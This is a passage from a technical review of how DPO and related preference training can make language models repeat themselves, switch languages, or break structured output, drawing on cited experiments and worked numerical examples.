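The example includes only the downward push and ignores shared parameters, and both simplifications matter. DPO also pushes the chosen token up. If "glossy" is the chosen word and "brown" the rejected one at the same point in the same sentence, the two pushes cancel on every other logit. The logit of "glossy" rises by 2 and that of "brown" falls by 2. The probabilities become 0.376 for "thick", 0.157 for "smooth", 0.463 for "glossy" and 0.004 for "brown". "Thick", which was the most likely token before the update, has lost probability and now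 ranks below "glossy".

Squeezing happens only after the chosen and rejected answers diverge, because from that point on the model predicts each rejected token after rejected text, where no chosen token offsets the downward push on the rejected token's probability.

A squeeze after rejected text can still affect what the model writes elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland express the effect of one training text on the log probabilities of another text as a product of three factors. The first is the push on the training text's logits. The second is a kind of similarity, measuring how strongly a parameter update for the training text moves the other text's logits. The third is the softmax's adjustment. The similarity factor carries the squeeze from one context to another, and nobody can work it out by hand for a real network. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for a simple classifier and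 acknowledge that it becomes more complicated when a language model is pushed both towards preferred text and away from rejected text. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the framework to other training methods, but its squeezing analysis also relies on a simplified model that treats the internal states as freely adjustable.

The weight σ(−βm) in the DPO gradient limits the downward push on rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take in images as well as text, argues that this limit is often too weak. In these models, squeezing occurs with "easy negatives", rejected answers for which the loss is already small but the downward push remains large and noisy. That fits how slowly the weight shrinks as the margin grows. On this view, the problem is the unregulated downward push rather than preference optimisation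 itself.

### What happened in real training runs

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log probability of many kinds of response, including the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to unrelated questions, and sentences with their words in random order.

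During DPO, none of the tracked responses became more likely. Even unrelated text lost probability much faster than it had during SFT at a similar learning rate. To find where the probability went, the researchers fed the model the chosen answer one token at a time and recorded the log probability of the model's most likely token at each position. The sum of these log probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. In an answer of 100 tokens, that would raise the top token's typical probability from 0.32 to 0.53. SFT had raised the chosen answer's own log probability from −130 to −90.

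So the predictions became much more peaked. The figure does not quite show that the token that was most likely before training gained the probability, because the researchers identified the most likely token again at each measurement. The total would also rise if training moved the probability to a different token.

They also tested the supposed cause by changing it. If the trouble comes from pushing against unlikely answers, making those answers likelier before DPO should reduce it. They ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers, then ordinary DPO. Other responses lost probability more slowly than in the standard run. The top-token total dropped when DPO began and then climbed more slowly than in the standard run. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the altered recipe's answers in 69% of comparisons with the standard recipe's, and Claude 3 preferred them in 60%. Before DPO,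 both had slightly favoured the standard recipe.

This is good evidence that the rejected answer's low probability contributes to the peaking. The evidence linking peaking to repetition is weaker. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a more peaked model samples repeated phrases more easily, but these experiments do not measure repetition. They cite Holtzman and colleagues for that link, whose work predates DPO. Eight epochs is also far longer than a usual DPO run.

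### Why the likeliest text can be a loop

A peaked distribution produces repetition only if its most likely token is a repeat. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, argues that the most likely output can be degenerate even if the model has made no error. His first example is a biased coin, for which the most likely sequence of flips is the same side every time.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and somebody flips it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are more than 10²⁸ of those mixed sequences, so the flips will almost never all be heads. A procedure that always picks the more likely side will produce 100 heads every time.

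Good answers, like the mixed sequences, share their probability among a very large number of wordings, while an empty answer has only one. If one training example in a thousand has an empty answer by mistake, a model that has learned the data perfectly gives the empty answer a probability of 0.001, which is far more than it gives any particular paragraph.

Yoshida searched for the exact most likely output of several models, including LLaMA-7B and two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca-7B and Guanaco-7B. He ran the two fine-tuned models on 1,000 prompts. Some of the most likely outputs were empty. In the fine-tuned models, this tended to happen on prompts where the sampled answers had low probabilities, which suggests that many different answers were possible. For the prompt "We are getting a new puppy", LLaMA-7B's most likely output was an exact copy of the prompt. DPO did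 not cause this, because LLaMA-7B is a plain pretrained model.

Ordinary sampling hardly ever produces such outputs, but they become more likely as the distribution becomes more peaked. If a coin's chance of landing heads rises from 0.6 to 0.99, more than a third of all runs of 100 flips will be all heads. Squeezing, which favours the most likely next token at each step, could have a similar effect on a text model. The analogy is imperfect because a string of such tokens need not be the most likely text as a whole.

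Unlike coin flips, each token in a text also depends on the ones before it. According to Liquid AI, a passage that has appeared once becomes more likely to appear again, and with every repetition the probability of each token in it rises towards 1. This can make loops much longer. Suppose a model has just written "stir stir" and will continue with another "stir" with a probability of 0.8. If that probability stayed constant, the chance of 50 more repetitions would be about 1 in 70,000. If instead each repetition halves the chance of leaving the loop, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05 and so on, the model has about a 65% chance of never leaving.

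Liquid AI counted which tokens most often started a loop in its early checkpoint, taking the start to be the first token of the first repeat. The token " the" accounted for 11.4% of loops, " So" for 4.5%, "Alternatively" for 3.2% and "Wait" for 2.6%. Liquid AI's explanation is that some tokens are likely almost everywhere, and a model falls back on them when it is uncertain or stuck on a hard problem. "Wait" may start a useful check of the working, or it may restart the same check repeatedly. Liquid AI also cites Duan and colleagues, who found that a model repeats an idea before it repeats the exact words.

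Low sampling temperatures make a loop harder to escape. Temperature divides all the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 exaggerates the differences between them. If there are only two possible tokens, a temperature of 0.67 raises the probability of the more likely one from 0.95 to 0.988. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the top token, so random sampling can't break the loop. Liquid AI still saw significant looping at 0.67, because a token with a probability near 1 leaves almost nothing for the alternatives.

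Squeezing would make both stages worse, because it would raise the probability of the fallback tokens where loops start and lower the probability of the alternatives that could end them. One piece of weak evidence suggests that preference training can do this. Liquid AI treats loops with a method related to DPO that pushes down only the token that starts the loop, and it reports that training for too long often created new loops, though its post gives no rate.

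### When the answer doesn't end

A loop reaches the length limit only if the model keeps failing to produce the end-of-sequence token. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured this failure directly in *TD-DPO* and also counted repetitions before and after DPO.

Their models play the therapist in Chinese-language dialogues with autistic children. They wanted to stop the models agreeing when a child makes a mistake or changes the subject. They first ran SFT on data from real clinical dialogues, then DPO on 912 preference pairs. They made most of the pairs by editing as few words as possible to turn a bad reply into a good one or the reverse. The replies were very short, averaging about 16 characters for chosen replies and 13 for rejected ones.

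DPO made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less likely to go along with the child, as intended. GPT-4.1 judged that 87% of replies did not go along with the child after DPO, up from 58% after SFT. However, the form of the replies got worse. The table shows the model's results on prompts with a child's mistake or evasion and on ordinary therapy dialogues. The last two rows are variants of DPO that change how it treats tokens shared by both answers.

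| Model | Tokens per reply, mistake prompts | Four-gram repetition, mistake prompts | Tokens per reply, ordinary dialogues | Four-gram repetition, ordinary dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.84 | 0.82% | 23.66 | 0.31% |
| After SFT | 9.54 | 0.98% | 10.25 | 0.58% |
| After DPO | 17.76 | 4.13% | 19.31 | 4.34% |
| DPO without shared tokens | 9.32 | 0.45% | 11.28 | 1.21% |
| TD-DPO | 7.75 | 0.33% | 10.31 | 0.94% |

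Repetition rose about fourfold on the mistake prompts and more than sevenfold on ordinary dialogues. Length alone does not explain this, because the original model wrote the longest replies and rarely repeated itself. On the mistake prompts, 10.4% of replies had 30 tokens or more after DPO, compared with 2.2% after SFT. If the shorter replies stayed at about ten tokens, the long ones must have averaged more than 80 to produce the overall mean. This suggests that a minority of replies ran on far too long while most remained normal.

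Lai and colleagues then gave each model a complete reference reply and measured the probability that it would stop there. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than after SFT. When they let the models continue for 16 more tokens, always choosing the most likely token, the DPO model's probability of stopping remained lower. The DPO model also had more cases in which this probability never rose above 0.3, and more in which it never rose above 0.5.

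A weaker tendency to stop can make a model much more likely to run past the points where a reply could reasonably end. Suppose a reply has five such points. A model that stops with a probability of 0.9 at each point will run past all five about once in 100,000 replies. With a probability of 0.3, it will do so in 17% of replies, and by then it may have little new to write and repeat itself.

The training data may partly explain the lower probability of stopping. The chosen replies were longer on average than the rejected ones, so DPO may have taught the model to avoid stopping early, which would also make it less likely to stop at the end of the reference. A preference for slightly longer replies would not produce loops by itself. The evidence linking the end-of-sequence token to repetition is also a correlation, since the experiment did not change that token's probability in isolation.

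The evidence about shared tokens is stronger because the researchers tested their effect with an intervention. They first compared each model with its SFT starting point and found that ordinary DPO changed the probabilities of shared tokens more than TD-DPO did, while the two methods changed the differing tokens by similar amounts. In a separate run, they removed the gradient from the shared tokens in both answers. Repetition on the mistake prompts dropped from 4.13% to 0.45%, and the model still resisted the child's mistakes as often as after ordinary DPO. In this setting, most of the extra repetition therefore depended on updates to tokens shared by both answers.

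TD-DPO gives the differing tokens a weight of 2 and the shared tokens a weight of 0.5, but only in the rejected answer. Using the same weights on both answers raised repetition to 1.41%, and using them only on the chosen answer raised it to 5.28%. The changes to shared tokens followed the same order. Lai and colleagues attribute this to overly strong updates on the chosen answer. A simpler explanation may be the balance between the updates that raise the probability of shared tokens and those that lower it. Weighting only the chosen answer halves the upward push and leaves the downward push at full strength, while weighting only the rejected answer does the reverse. Repetition was highest when only the chosen answer was weighted, which is also where the balance was most strongly downward.

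The analysis by Yuan and colleagues in the previous section could connect the two findings, though this is still a conjecture. In their simplified model, shared tokens that follow the edited word can lose probability in the chosen answer too. Both answers end with the end-of-sequence token, so DPO could lower its probability in the same way if the loss includes it. The replies in this study were far shorter than those in most preference data, and the repetition figures come from one model in one specialised field.

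### Which tokens should gain?

Squeezing and the unembedding account lead to different predictions about which word takes over. Under squeezing, it is the token that was already most likely, regardless of its meaning. Under the unembedding account (Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues), it is a token whose unembedding aligns with the difference between the chosen and rejected unembeddings, even if that token was unlikely before.

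Swapping the labels in a pair would help to distinguish squeezing from the effect of the unembedding difference. The difference would change sign, so the tokens that had gained the most from it would now lose the most. Squeezing would still raise the probability of the same token, if that token was the most likely one after both answers. The top-token totals cannot replace this test because they do not record which token was the most likely.

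Ren and Sutherland write that the conclusions of Razin and colleagues align well with their own. The two accounts are compatible, but they apply most clearly at different points in an answer. In Theorem 2, the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, and the upward push cancels the squeeze on the logits. Squeezing occurs only after the two texts have diverged, which is the case at almost every position in a typical pair of long answers.

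Squeezing is the more natural explanation for loops on common words. Tokens such as " the" and " So" are likely in many contexts, whatever the preference pair was about, and they topped Liquid AI's count of tokens that start loops. A loop on a rare word related to the training pairs would suggest that the unembeddings are the cause instead. So would a loop on a word from another language, because such a word is rarely the most likely next token in an English sentence and squeezing would normally lower its probability.

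## Why does the model switch into another language?

A multilingual model can continue almost any sentence in several languages, but the user usually wants only one. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls output in any other language "language confusion". The term excludes natural mixing, such as a Japanese writer's use of the abbreviation "AI".

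Language confusion can affect a whole answer, a line or a single word. Llama 3 70B Instruct answered a Japanese request for an essay on rowing exercise entirely in English. Mixtral 8x7B began a Chinese answer about the uses of oil, then switched to German mid-sentence and continued in German. Command R put the English word "would" into a Korean sentence for schoolchildren, then continued in Korean.

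### Pass rates at each training stage

Marchisio and colleagues measure language confusion with two pass rates. The line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language, according to an automatic language identifier. The word-level pass rate is the share of those passing answers that contain no words from another language. For languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the word test checks only for English words, so it would miss a Russian word in a Korean answer.

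To see how training affects these rates, they took the base version of Cohere's Command R model and gave it SFT followed by preference tuning, once with English data only and once with some multilingual data. In the monolingual test, the user writes in the language of the desired answer. In the cross-lingual test, an English prompt asks for an answer in another language.

| Training of Command R Base | Lines, monolingual | Lines, cross-lingual | Words, monolingual | Words, cross-lingual |
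|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 1.1% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| English SFT | 77.8% | 78.3% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| English SFT, then preference tuning | 74.3% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3% | 78.2% | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| Multilingual SFT, then preference tuning | 98.9% | 89.4% | 93.4% | 86.9% |

Preference tuning raised the line-level pass rate in three of the four comparisons but lowered the word-level rate in all four, by 2.1 to 5.3 points. The smallest fall is only slightly larger than the spread of about 1.5 points that the researchers saw when they repeated the test on the finished Command R. In the cross-lingual test, more answers passed the line test after preference tuning, so the word test included answers it had previously skipped, which might explain part of the fall there. This can't explain the largest fall, in the monolingual test with English data, where both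 rates dropped.

The language of the training data had a bigger effect on whether the model switched language for whole lines. The monolingual line-level rate was 98.3% with multilingual SFT, compared with 77.8% with English SFT, even though only a tenth of the multilingual mix was multilingual data. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) report a similar contrast in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*. Llama3-8B often switched lines into another language, mostly English, while a version with multilingual tuning almost never did.

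Marchisio and colleagues suggest that DPO's effect on probabilities could explain the decline at word level. If preference learning makes the tokens it trains on, such as common English words, less likely, then rare and unseen tokens become relatively more likely. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to explore, but it does not fit their own measurements well. The word-level rate in the table counts English words that appear in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese text, and making common English words less likely should reduce such intrusions. They also describe this training step only as preference tuning and do not say that it used DPO.

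### At the switching point

A switch begins at a single token position, which researchers call a confusion point. Marchisio and colleagues found nine confusion points among 1,500 token positions (0.6%) in Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts, but these affected five of the 15 answers.

At the points where the model switched language, its next-token probabilities were unusually spread out, so the sampler was choosing among 3.56 candidates on average, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. In one case, the English word "called" was only the third most likely token, with a probability of 0.221, but the sampler picked it. Switches of this kind are more common at higher sampling temperatures. Command R's monolingual word-level pass rate fell from 97.2% at a temperature of 0 to 86.5% at a temperature of 1.

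In other models, the wrong-language token is often the most likely one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, tested Qwen3-8B on translation tasks chosen to trigger confusion. At the confusion points, the most likely token was in the wrong language in 56.74% of cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29%. Always taking the most likely token therefore only reduced the share of answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 4.2%.

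When the Hebrew and English versions of the next word are almost equally likely, a small change can reverse their order. Suppose that the next word in a Hebrew sentence has a probability of 0.45 in Hebrew and 0.40 in English, with 0.15 left for everything else. Raising the English token's logit by 0.12 changes the probabilities to 0.428 for Hebrew and 0.429 for English. With random sampling, the model would switch to English only slightly more often than before, but a model that always takes the top token would now switch every time.

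Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the lengths of the unembeddings. A longer unembedding can produce a higher logit even if it points in a less suitable direction. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have unembeddings in the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from low-resource languages (those with little training text). When the researchers divided each logit at one confusion point by the length of its unembedding, the wrong-language tokens dropped out of the top ten. They note that differences in length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, because tokens in both languages tend to have long unembeddings.

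Their remedy does not change the model's weights. It adds a small network, called the gate, that uses the model's internal state at each step to predict which groups of languages are acceptable for the next token. If the sampler could pick a token from an unacceptable group, the gate blocks that group. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%. Translation quality did not fall, so the model usually had an adequate word available in the right language. The gate also suppresses some legitimate mixing. On texts whose reference translations contain Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with such letters fell from 46.3% to 25.9%.

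After a switch, the model predicts the next token from text that includes the wrong-language token. In ordinary writing, the word after a German word is usually German too, so the switch can sustain itself. If each wrong-language token leads to another with a probability of 0.5, the average run lasts two tokens. At 0.98, it lasts 50. A difference in this probability could alone explain why the Korean answer contained only a stray "would" while Mixtral slid into German.

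In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found that models that began an answer in the wrong language almost never switched to the right one. But their prompts mixed English and Korean, which may have helped keep the models in the wrong language.

By making predictions more peaked, the squeezing effect should make switches rarer at confusion points where the wrong-language token is unlikely but the sampler occasionally picks it. At confusion points where that token already ranks first, the effect would make it even more likely.

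### Does the loss push towards a translation?

The theorem on unembeddings suggests a more direct link to DPO. Among tokens outside the pair, those whose unembeddings point along the difference W⁺ − W⁻ gain the most. A translation of the chosen word is an obvious candidate because it has the same meaning. If every training pair is in English, the translation never appears in a rejected answer, so no pair directly lowers its probability.

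An invented example shows how far this could go. Let the first coordinate of each vector stand for agreement and the second for language, with positive values for English. Give "yes" the unembedding (2, 1), "no" (−2, 1) and the French "oui" (2, −1). Let the internal state be (0, 2). If "yes" is chosen and "no" rejected, the difference is (4, 0). The language coordinate has cancelled out, so the push towards agreement is the same in both languages. Moving the internal state to (0.5, 2) gives:

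| | yes (chosen) | no (rejected) | oui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| After | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

The probabilities of "oui" and "yes" have both risen by 75%, so "yes" is still 55 times as likely. Increasing both probabilities by the same factor makes the translation more likely, but it cannot make the translation overtake the chosen word.

The translation would have to gain faster than the chosen word to overtake it. That can happen if the chosen word is less distinctively English than the rejected one. If "yes" had the unembedding (2, 0.5), the difference would be (4, −0.5), which points slightly away from English. Its product with the unembedding would then be 8.5 for "oui" and 7.75 for "yes". Real models may have something like this language coordinate. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *TLPO* that when training suppresses a few tokens of one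 language, the language's other tokens fall with them.

The appendix of Razin and colleagues offers a rough check on the hypothesis. For each of their one-token set-ups, it lists the three tokens that had gained the most probability after 5, 25 and 100 steps. The lists cover OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO after SFT, with DPO alone and with IPO. Nearly all the tokens that gained are English. These are the most notable exceptions, all from Gemma-2B:

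| Token | Chosen over rejected | Training | Step | Runs | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si | No over Never | DPO without SFT | 5 | 1 of 10 | +0.051 |
| Oui | Yes over No | IPO | 25 | 2 of 10 | +0.00034 |
| potrebbero (Italian, "they could") | No over Never | DPO after SFT | 5 | 1 of 10 | +0.00004 |

Only "Oui", which comes from IPO runs, translates the chosen word. "Si" may be a Romance-language "yes", which would fit the rise of the English "Yes" in most runs of the same set-up, but it could also mean "if" or be the first two letters of a longer word. A few unrelated foreign words also appear in the lists with negligible gains or tiny losses, because hardly any other token gained anything.

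The tables give the translation hypothesis very little support, but they are a weak test of it. The prompts were in English, and the lists rank tokens by the absolute increase in their probability, not by how many times more likely they became. A translation that became ten times as likely, rising from one in a million to one in 100,000, would not have appeared if three English tokens gained more probability.

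### Stray scripts after each stage

Oh and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a link with DPO by comparing models from successive training stages. Their prompts mixed English and Korean, using the grammar of one language and replacing some noun phrases with words from the other. For example, an English question about exercise might contain the Korean for "warm-up set". Native speakers of both languages judged which language the answer should be in, and they normally chose the language of the grammar.

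They then counted the answers that contained characters from scripts that did not belong in the conversation, such as Cyrillic or Arabic. All the models have 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Training after the base model | Korean grammar | English grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Base | none | 0.24% | 0.38% |
| Olmo SFT | SFT | 1.88% | 0.64% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct-DPO | SFT, DPO | 7.77% | 3.45% |
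| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 10.25% | 3.45% |
| Qwen 2.5 Base | none | 0.24% | 0.26% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | SFT, RLHF | 2.00% | 0.26% |
| QwQ | reinforcement learning | 9.42% | 0.51% |

In Olmo, the largest increase came at the DPO stage. Stray scripts became about four times as common on prompts with Korean grammar and five times as common on those with English grammar. The true rates may be higher, because the count excludes Chinese characters, which can be legitimate in Korean.

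Some intrusions look like the translations that the hypothesis predicts. In a Korean answer about Liberation Day, the Olmo DPO model wrote the word for "colonialism" partly in Cyrillic and partly in Korean letters. The meaning was right and the sounds roughly matched. Oh and colleagues suggest that models may link languages through pronunciation. Cyrillic was the most common stray script, appearing in 36 of the 66 affected answers to prompts with Korean grammar.

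This comparison measures the effect of the whole DPO stage, including its data. Olmo's preference pairs came largely from other models, so the stage introduced new text as well as a new loss. Answer length alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Longer answers would have more chances to contain a stray character, but if the risk per token had stayed the same, answers to prompts with Korean grammar would have had to become more than four times as long.

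To isolate the effect of the DPO loss, researchers could train the SFT model further on the chosen answers alone, compare it with a model trained by DPO on the full pairs, and count stray characters per token in the output of each. Neither Oh and colleagues nor Marchisio and colleagues report that comparison, so their results show that switching can increase after preference training, but not that the DPO loss causes it.

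Reinforcement learning without DPO can have a similar effect. Oh and colleagues list reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as QwQ's only training after the base model, and QwQ switched languages more often than the Olmo DPO model on prompts with Korean grammar. Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's report that its reasoning model R1 mixed languages significantly during training. A reward for staying in one language reduced the mixing but measurably lowered performance. Zhang and colleagues argue that models reason less well in low-resource languages, so a reward for correct answers alone encourages them to switch.

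### Choosing the wrong language from the start

Oh and colleagues also tested whether the main language of each answer was the expected one. The Olmo DPO model was much worse at this when the answer should have been in English:

| Languages in the prompt | Right language when English was expected | Right language when the other language was expected |
|---|---|---|
| English and Korean | 54.27% | 98.98% |
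| English and Chinese | 32.47% | 97.42% |
| English and Indonesian | 31.46% | 93.81% |

Other developers' models also tended not to answer in English. GPT-5.1 answered in English for only 8.8% of the English questions that contained Chinese phrases. When a prompt explicitly stated which language to use, all the models almost always used it. These failures therefore come from incorrectly inferring which language the user wants, and they can occur in fluent text.

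SFT and preference training strengthened the lean towards Korean. In both the Olmo and Qwen families, models with this training answered correctly in Korean more often than the base models did, and correctly in English less often. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly reversed this. In Marchisio and colleagues' experiments, English-only training pushed models towards English instead, so preference training does not always push models towards the same language.

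Oh and colleagues then used DPO to correct the lean. They built 1,079 pairs in which the chosen answer was in the language of the prompt's grammar and the rejected one was not. They sampled the answers from the Olmo DPO model, adding an explicit language instruction when it did not otherwise answer in the right language. They trained that model on the pairs for one epoch at a beta of 0.1. This was not quite standard DPO, because they left out the reference model to save memory.

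The share of English questions with Korean phrases that received an English answer rose by eight or nine percentage points (the paper's text and table give slightly different figures). For questions with Chinese phrases, which were absent from the training pairs, the share rose by about 16 points. But on longer prompts that combined an English instruction with Korean material, the share of answers in the expected language fell from 47.9% to 43.8%. The training pairs contained no prompts of this kind, and the result comes from a single training run.

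## Why does formatted output lose its structure?

Structured output can fail at error rates that nobody would notice in prose. A reader can understand a sentence with a missing comma, but a JSON parser, the program that reads the text as data, rejects a whole object over one. The syntax is just as strict for code and for tool calls, the messages a model sends to make another program run a search or a calculation.

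### Small errors multiply

Suppose an answer contains 200 structural tokens, such as brackets, commas and quotation marks, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer invalid. If the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others, 82% of its answers will be valid (0.999²⁰⁰). At a probability of 0.99, only 13% will be valid. To make 99% of its answers valid, the model would need a probability of 0.99995 per token.

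DPO could cause a decline of this size with little visible change in the training statistics. If the probability of each of the 200 tokens drops from 0.999 to 0.99, the log probability of the whole answer falls by only 1.8. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the log probability of the chosen answers fell by more than 25 times that amount.

The calculation is a rough guide. It assumes the model samples from its unmodified probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of a token with only one alternative would rise from 0.99 to 0.9999, and 98% of the answers would be valid. JSON also allows some variation, such as extra spaces.

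The prompt also affects how often formatting breaks. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025) describes a competition entry in which Llama-3 sometimes added extra quotation marks, omitted commas or left braces unclosed, which crashed the official scorer. Initially, 16% of outputs did not parse. The entrants cut this to 2% without retraining by putting the prompt's example answers in marked JSON blocks and telling the model to output only valid JSON. For an answer with 200 structural tokens, that is equivalent to raising the chance that each token is correct from 0.9991 to 0.9999.

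Formatted output can go wrong in three ways:

- The syntax does not parse, for example because a comma is missing.
- The answer is well formed but in the wrong format, such as a paragraph where the prompt asked for a single letter.
- The answer stops too early or never stops.

Stopping errors and syntax errors overlap, since a JSON object that stops too early lacks its closing bracket. There is much better evidence that DPO affects when a model stops than that it breaks syntax.

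### Up in one answer, down in the other

Both answers in a pair usually share many structural tokens. As with the shared words discussed earlier, the loss pushes these tokens up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one. For example, the chosen answer might be {"capital": "Oslo"} and the rejected one {"capital": "Bergen"}. The text before the city is the same in both answers, so the opposite pushes on those tokens cancel. The closing bracket follows "Oslo" in one answer and "Bergen" in the other, so the loss pushes it up in one context and down in a nearly identical one.

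The result depends on how sure the model is of the bracket in each context. In the simplified setting used earlier for answers that differ in one word, one step of unit size changes the log probability of a shared token in the chosen answer by

2 · (1 − p⁺) · (p⁻ − p⁺)

where p⁺ is the token's probability in the chosen answer and p⁻ its probability in the rejected one.

A bracket with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 loses only about 0.00002, less than a two-thousandth of what each shared token lost in the earlier example, where the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.7. The conflict should therefore have little effect at first on a bracket that the model predicts with near certainty. It should matter more where more than one token is plausible, such as after a list item, where a comma or a closing bracket could follow, or after a sentence, where the answer could end or continue.

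Small drops in probability can build up, though. By the time the bracket's probability has fallen from 0.999 to 0.99 in the chosen answer, it has fallen from 0.99 to 0.91 in the rejected one. The net downward push on its logit is then nine times as strong as at the start, ignoring the shrinking weight in the DPO loss.

### Llama 3's formatting tokens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta saw faults of this kind while training its Llama 3 models. The models use special header tokens to mark who is speaking and termination tokens to end a message. When these tokens counted in the DPO loss, the models could repeat themselves at the end of an answer or abruptly produce a termination token. Meta therefore left the special tokens out of the loss for both the preferred and the rejected answers.

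Meta hypothesises that formatted output loses its structure because the loss requires the model to make the same tokens both more and less likely. It gives no failure rates with and without the mask. It also added an NLL term, so one cannot tell from the finished models what the mask did by itself.

Both symptoms point to the termination token more than to the header. A header at the start of both answers follows the same prompt, so its gradients would cancel even without a mask. The termination token follows two different texts, so its gradients may not cancel. If training lowers the token's probability overall, answers run on, and if training raises it, they end too soon. The therapy-dialogue experiment by Lai and colleagues supports this account, since their model became less likely to stop after DPO and repeated itself far less when shared tokens had no gradient.

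Masking a token removes it from the loss, but training on the other tokens can still change its probability through the shared parameters. A mask that covers too much may also discard useful information. When Lai and colleagues masked every shared token, 87.91% of replies resisted the child's mistake, compared with 92.31% for TD-DPO, which keeps shared tokens in the loss. They conclude that shared tokens give the model necessary context. But their mask covered ordinary words, while Meta's covered only special tokens.

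### JSON pairs that differ in a few tokens

The overlap between answers is greatest when both are JSON. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained six models to extract labelled records from messages between patients and clinicians (the PV-Miner dataset) and from scientific text (SciERC). Each rejected answer was a copy of the correct one with a plausible error, such as a wrong label or a missing record. Both answers were valid JSON, so the models were never trained on a pair that penalised broken syntax.

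The researchers argue that DPO wastes much of its update on brackets and field names that both answers share, and that it can make rare but correct labels less likely even as the margin grows. Their gradient measurements show that a visible part of the update went to these shared tokens in DPO and its variants.

One proposed method adds an SFT-style reward for any token in the preferred response whose probability is below a threshold, 0.87 in the standard setting. This reward applied mostly to labels and links but sometimes to brackets and punctuation, so the probabilities of some structural tokens were well below what long outputs need to be reliable. Some of that uncertainty may be legitimate, because a comma after one record commits the model to writing another.

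DPO had a mixed effect on accuracy, measured by F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. On PV-Miner's main labels, DPO changed the score by between −5.1 and +3.4 points relative to SFT, depending on the model. IPO, the fixed-margin variant, lowered it by 12 to 75 points.

In Llama-3.1-8B, IPO also cut the score for locating the supporting text from 86.94 to 6.00. Unparsable JSON could explain a drop this large, while confusion between similar labels seems unlikely to. However, F1 scores do not distinguish unparsable JSON from other errors. On SciERC, IPO scored close to SFT, so it does not always break JSON output.

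### Fewer endless answers, fewer bare letters

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *CantoneseLLM v2* that DPO repaired one formatting fault but made another much worse. They adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to Cantonese. The models write their reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, then give a final answer.

SFT damaged this format in both models. The researchers had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the 8B model's SFT examples, and after SFT the model gave no reasoning in 64.5% of its samples. The 30B model often reached an answer and then repeated phrases such as "but wait" until it ran out of tokens.

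The researchers built preference pairs from each model's own answers, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge. In 88.1% of the 8B model's pairs, one answer had a reasoning block and the other did not. Before DPO, that model left the block empty on six of eight test prompts, and afterwards on none. The 30B model's results on multiple-choice benchmarks were more mixed:

| Share of answers | After SFT | After DPO |
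|---|---|---|
| Reached the limit of 16,384 tokens | 24.9% | 12.5% |
| Never closed the reasoning block | 24.4% | 11.6% |
| Reached the limit on MMLU, an English exam benchmark | 33.7% | 7.9% |
| Gave only the letter of the chosen option | 70% | 10% |

Before SFT, 99% of answers were bare letters, as the system prompt required. The bare-letter percentages appear in the source without a model name, but the surrounding passage is about the 30B model.

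The reduction in endless answers came mostly from MMLU. If the researchers used its standard set of 14,042 questions, the share of answers that reached the length limit on questions outside MMLU fell only from about 18% to 16%.

Endless answers could explain most of the first drop in bare letters, from 99% to 70%. After SFT, about a quarter of answers ran out of tokens while still reasoning, so they never reached the letter. Endless answers cannot explain the second drop, because 87.5% of answers after DPO ended before the token limit.

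Cheng and colleagues blame the way they selected the pairs. Their selection score rewarded length but not following instructions, and they required the chosen answer to have a longer final part than the rejected one. In the 30B model's pairs, the final part averaged 1,861 tokens in chosen answers and 880 in rejected ones. The judge received only the user's last message, so it could not penalise an answer for ignoring a format set in the system prompt.

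The judge does not seem to have favoured long answers. It gave the 30B model's answers an average overall score of 3.78 out of 5 under a plain prompt, and 3.53 when the prompt also asked for extreme detail.

The length rule may have contributed to both results. It would tend to reject answers that get stuck in their reasoning, since they have no final part, just as it would tend to reject a bare letter. Likelihood displacement is a less convincing explanation for the lost letters, because in the 30B run both the chosen and the rejected answers became more likely than under the reference model, and the chosen ones gained more. Preference accuracy settled at 92.6%, and the researchers note that the run would have looked successful from the training curves alone.

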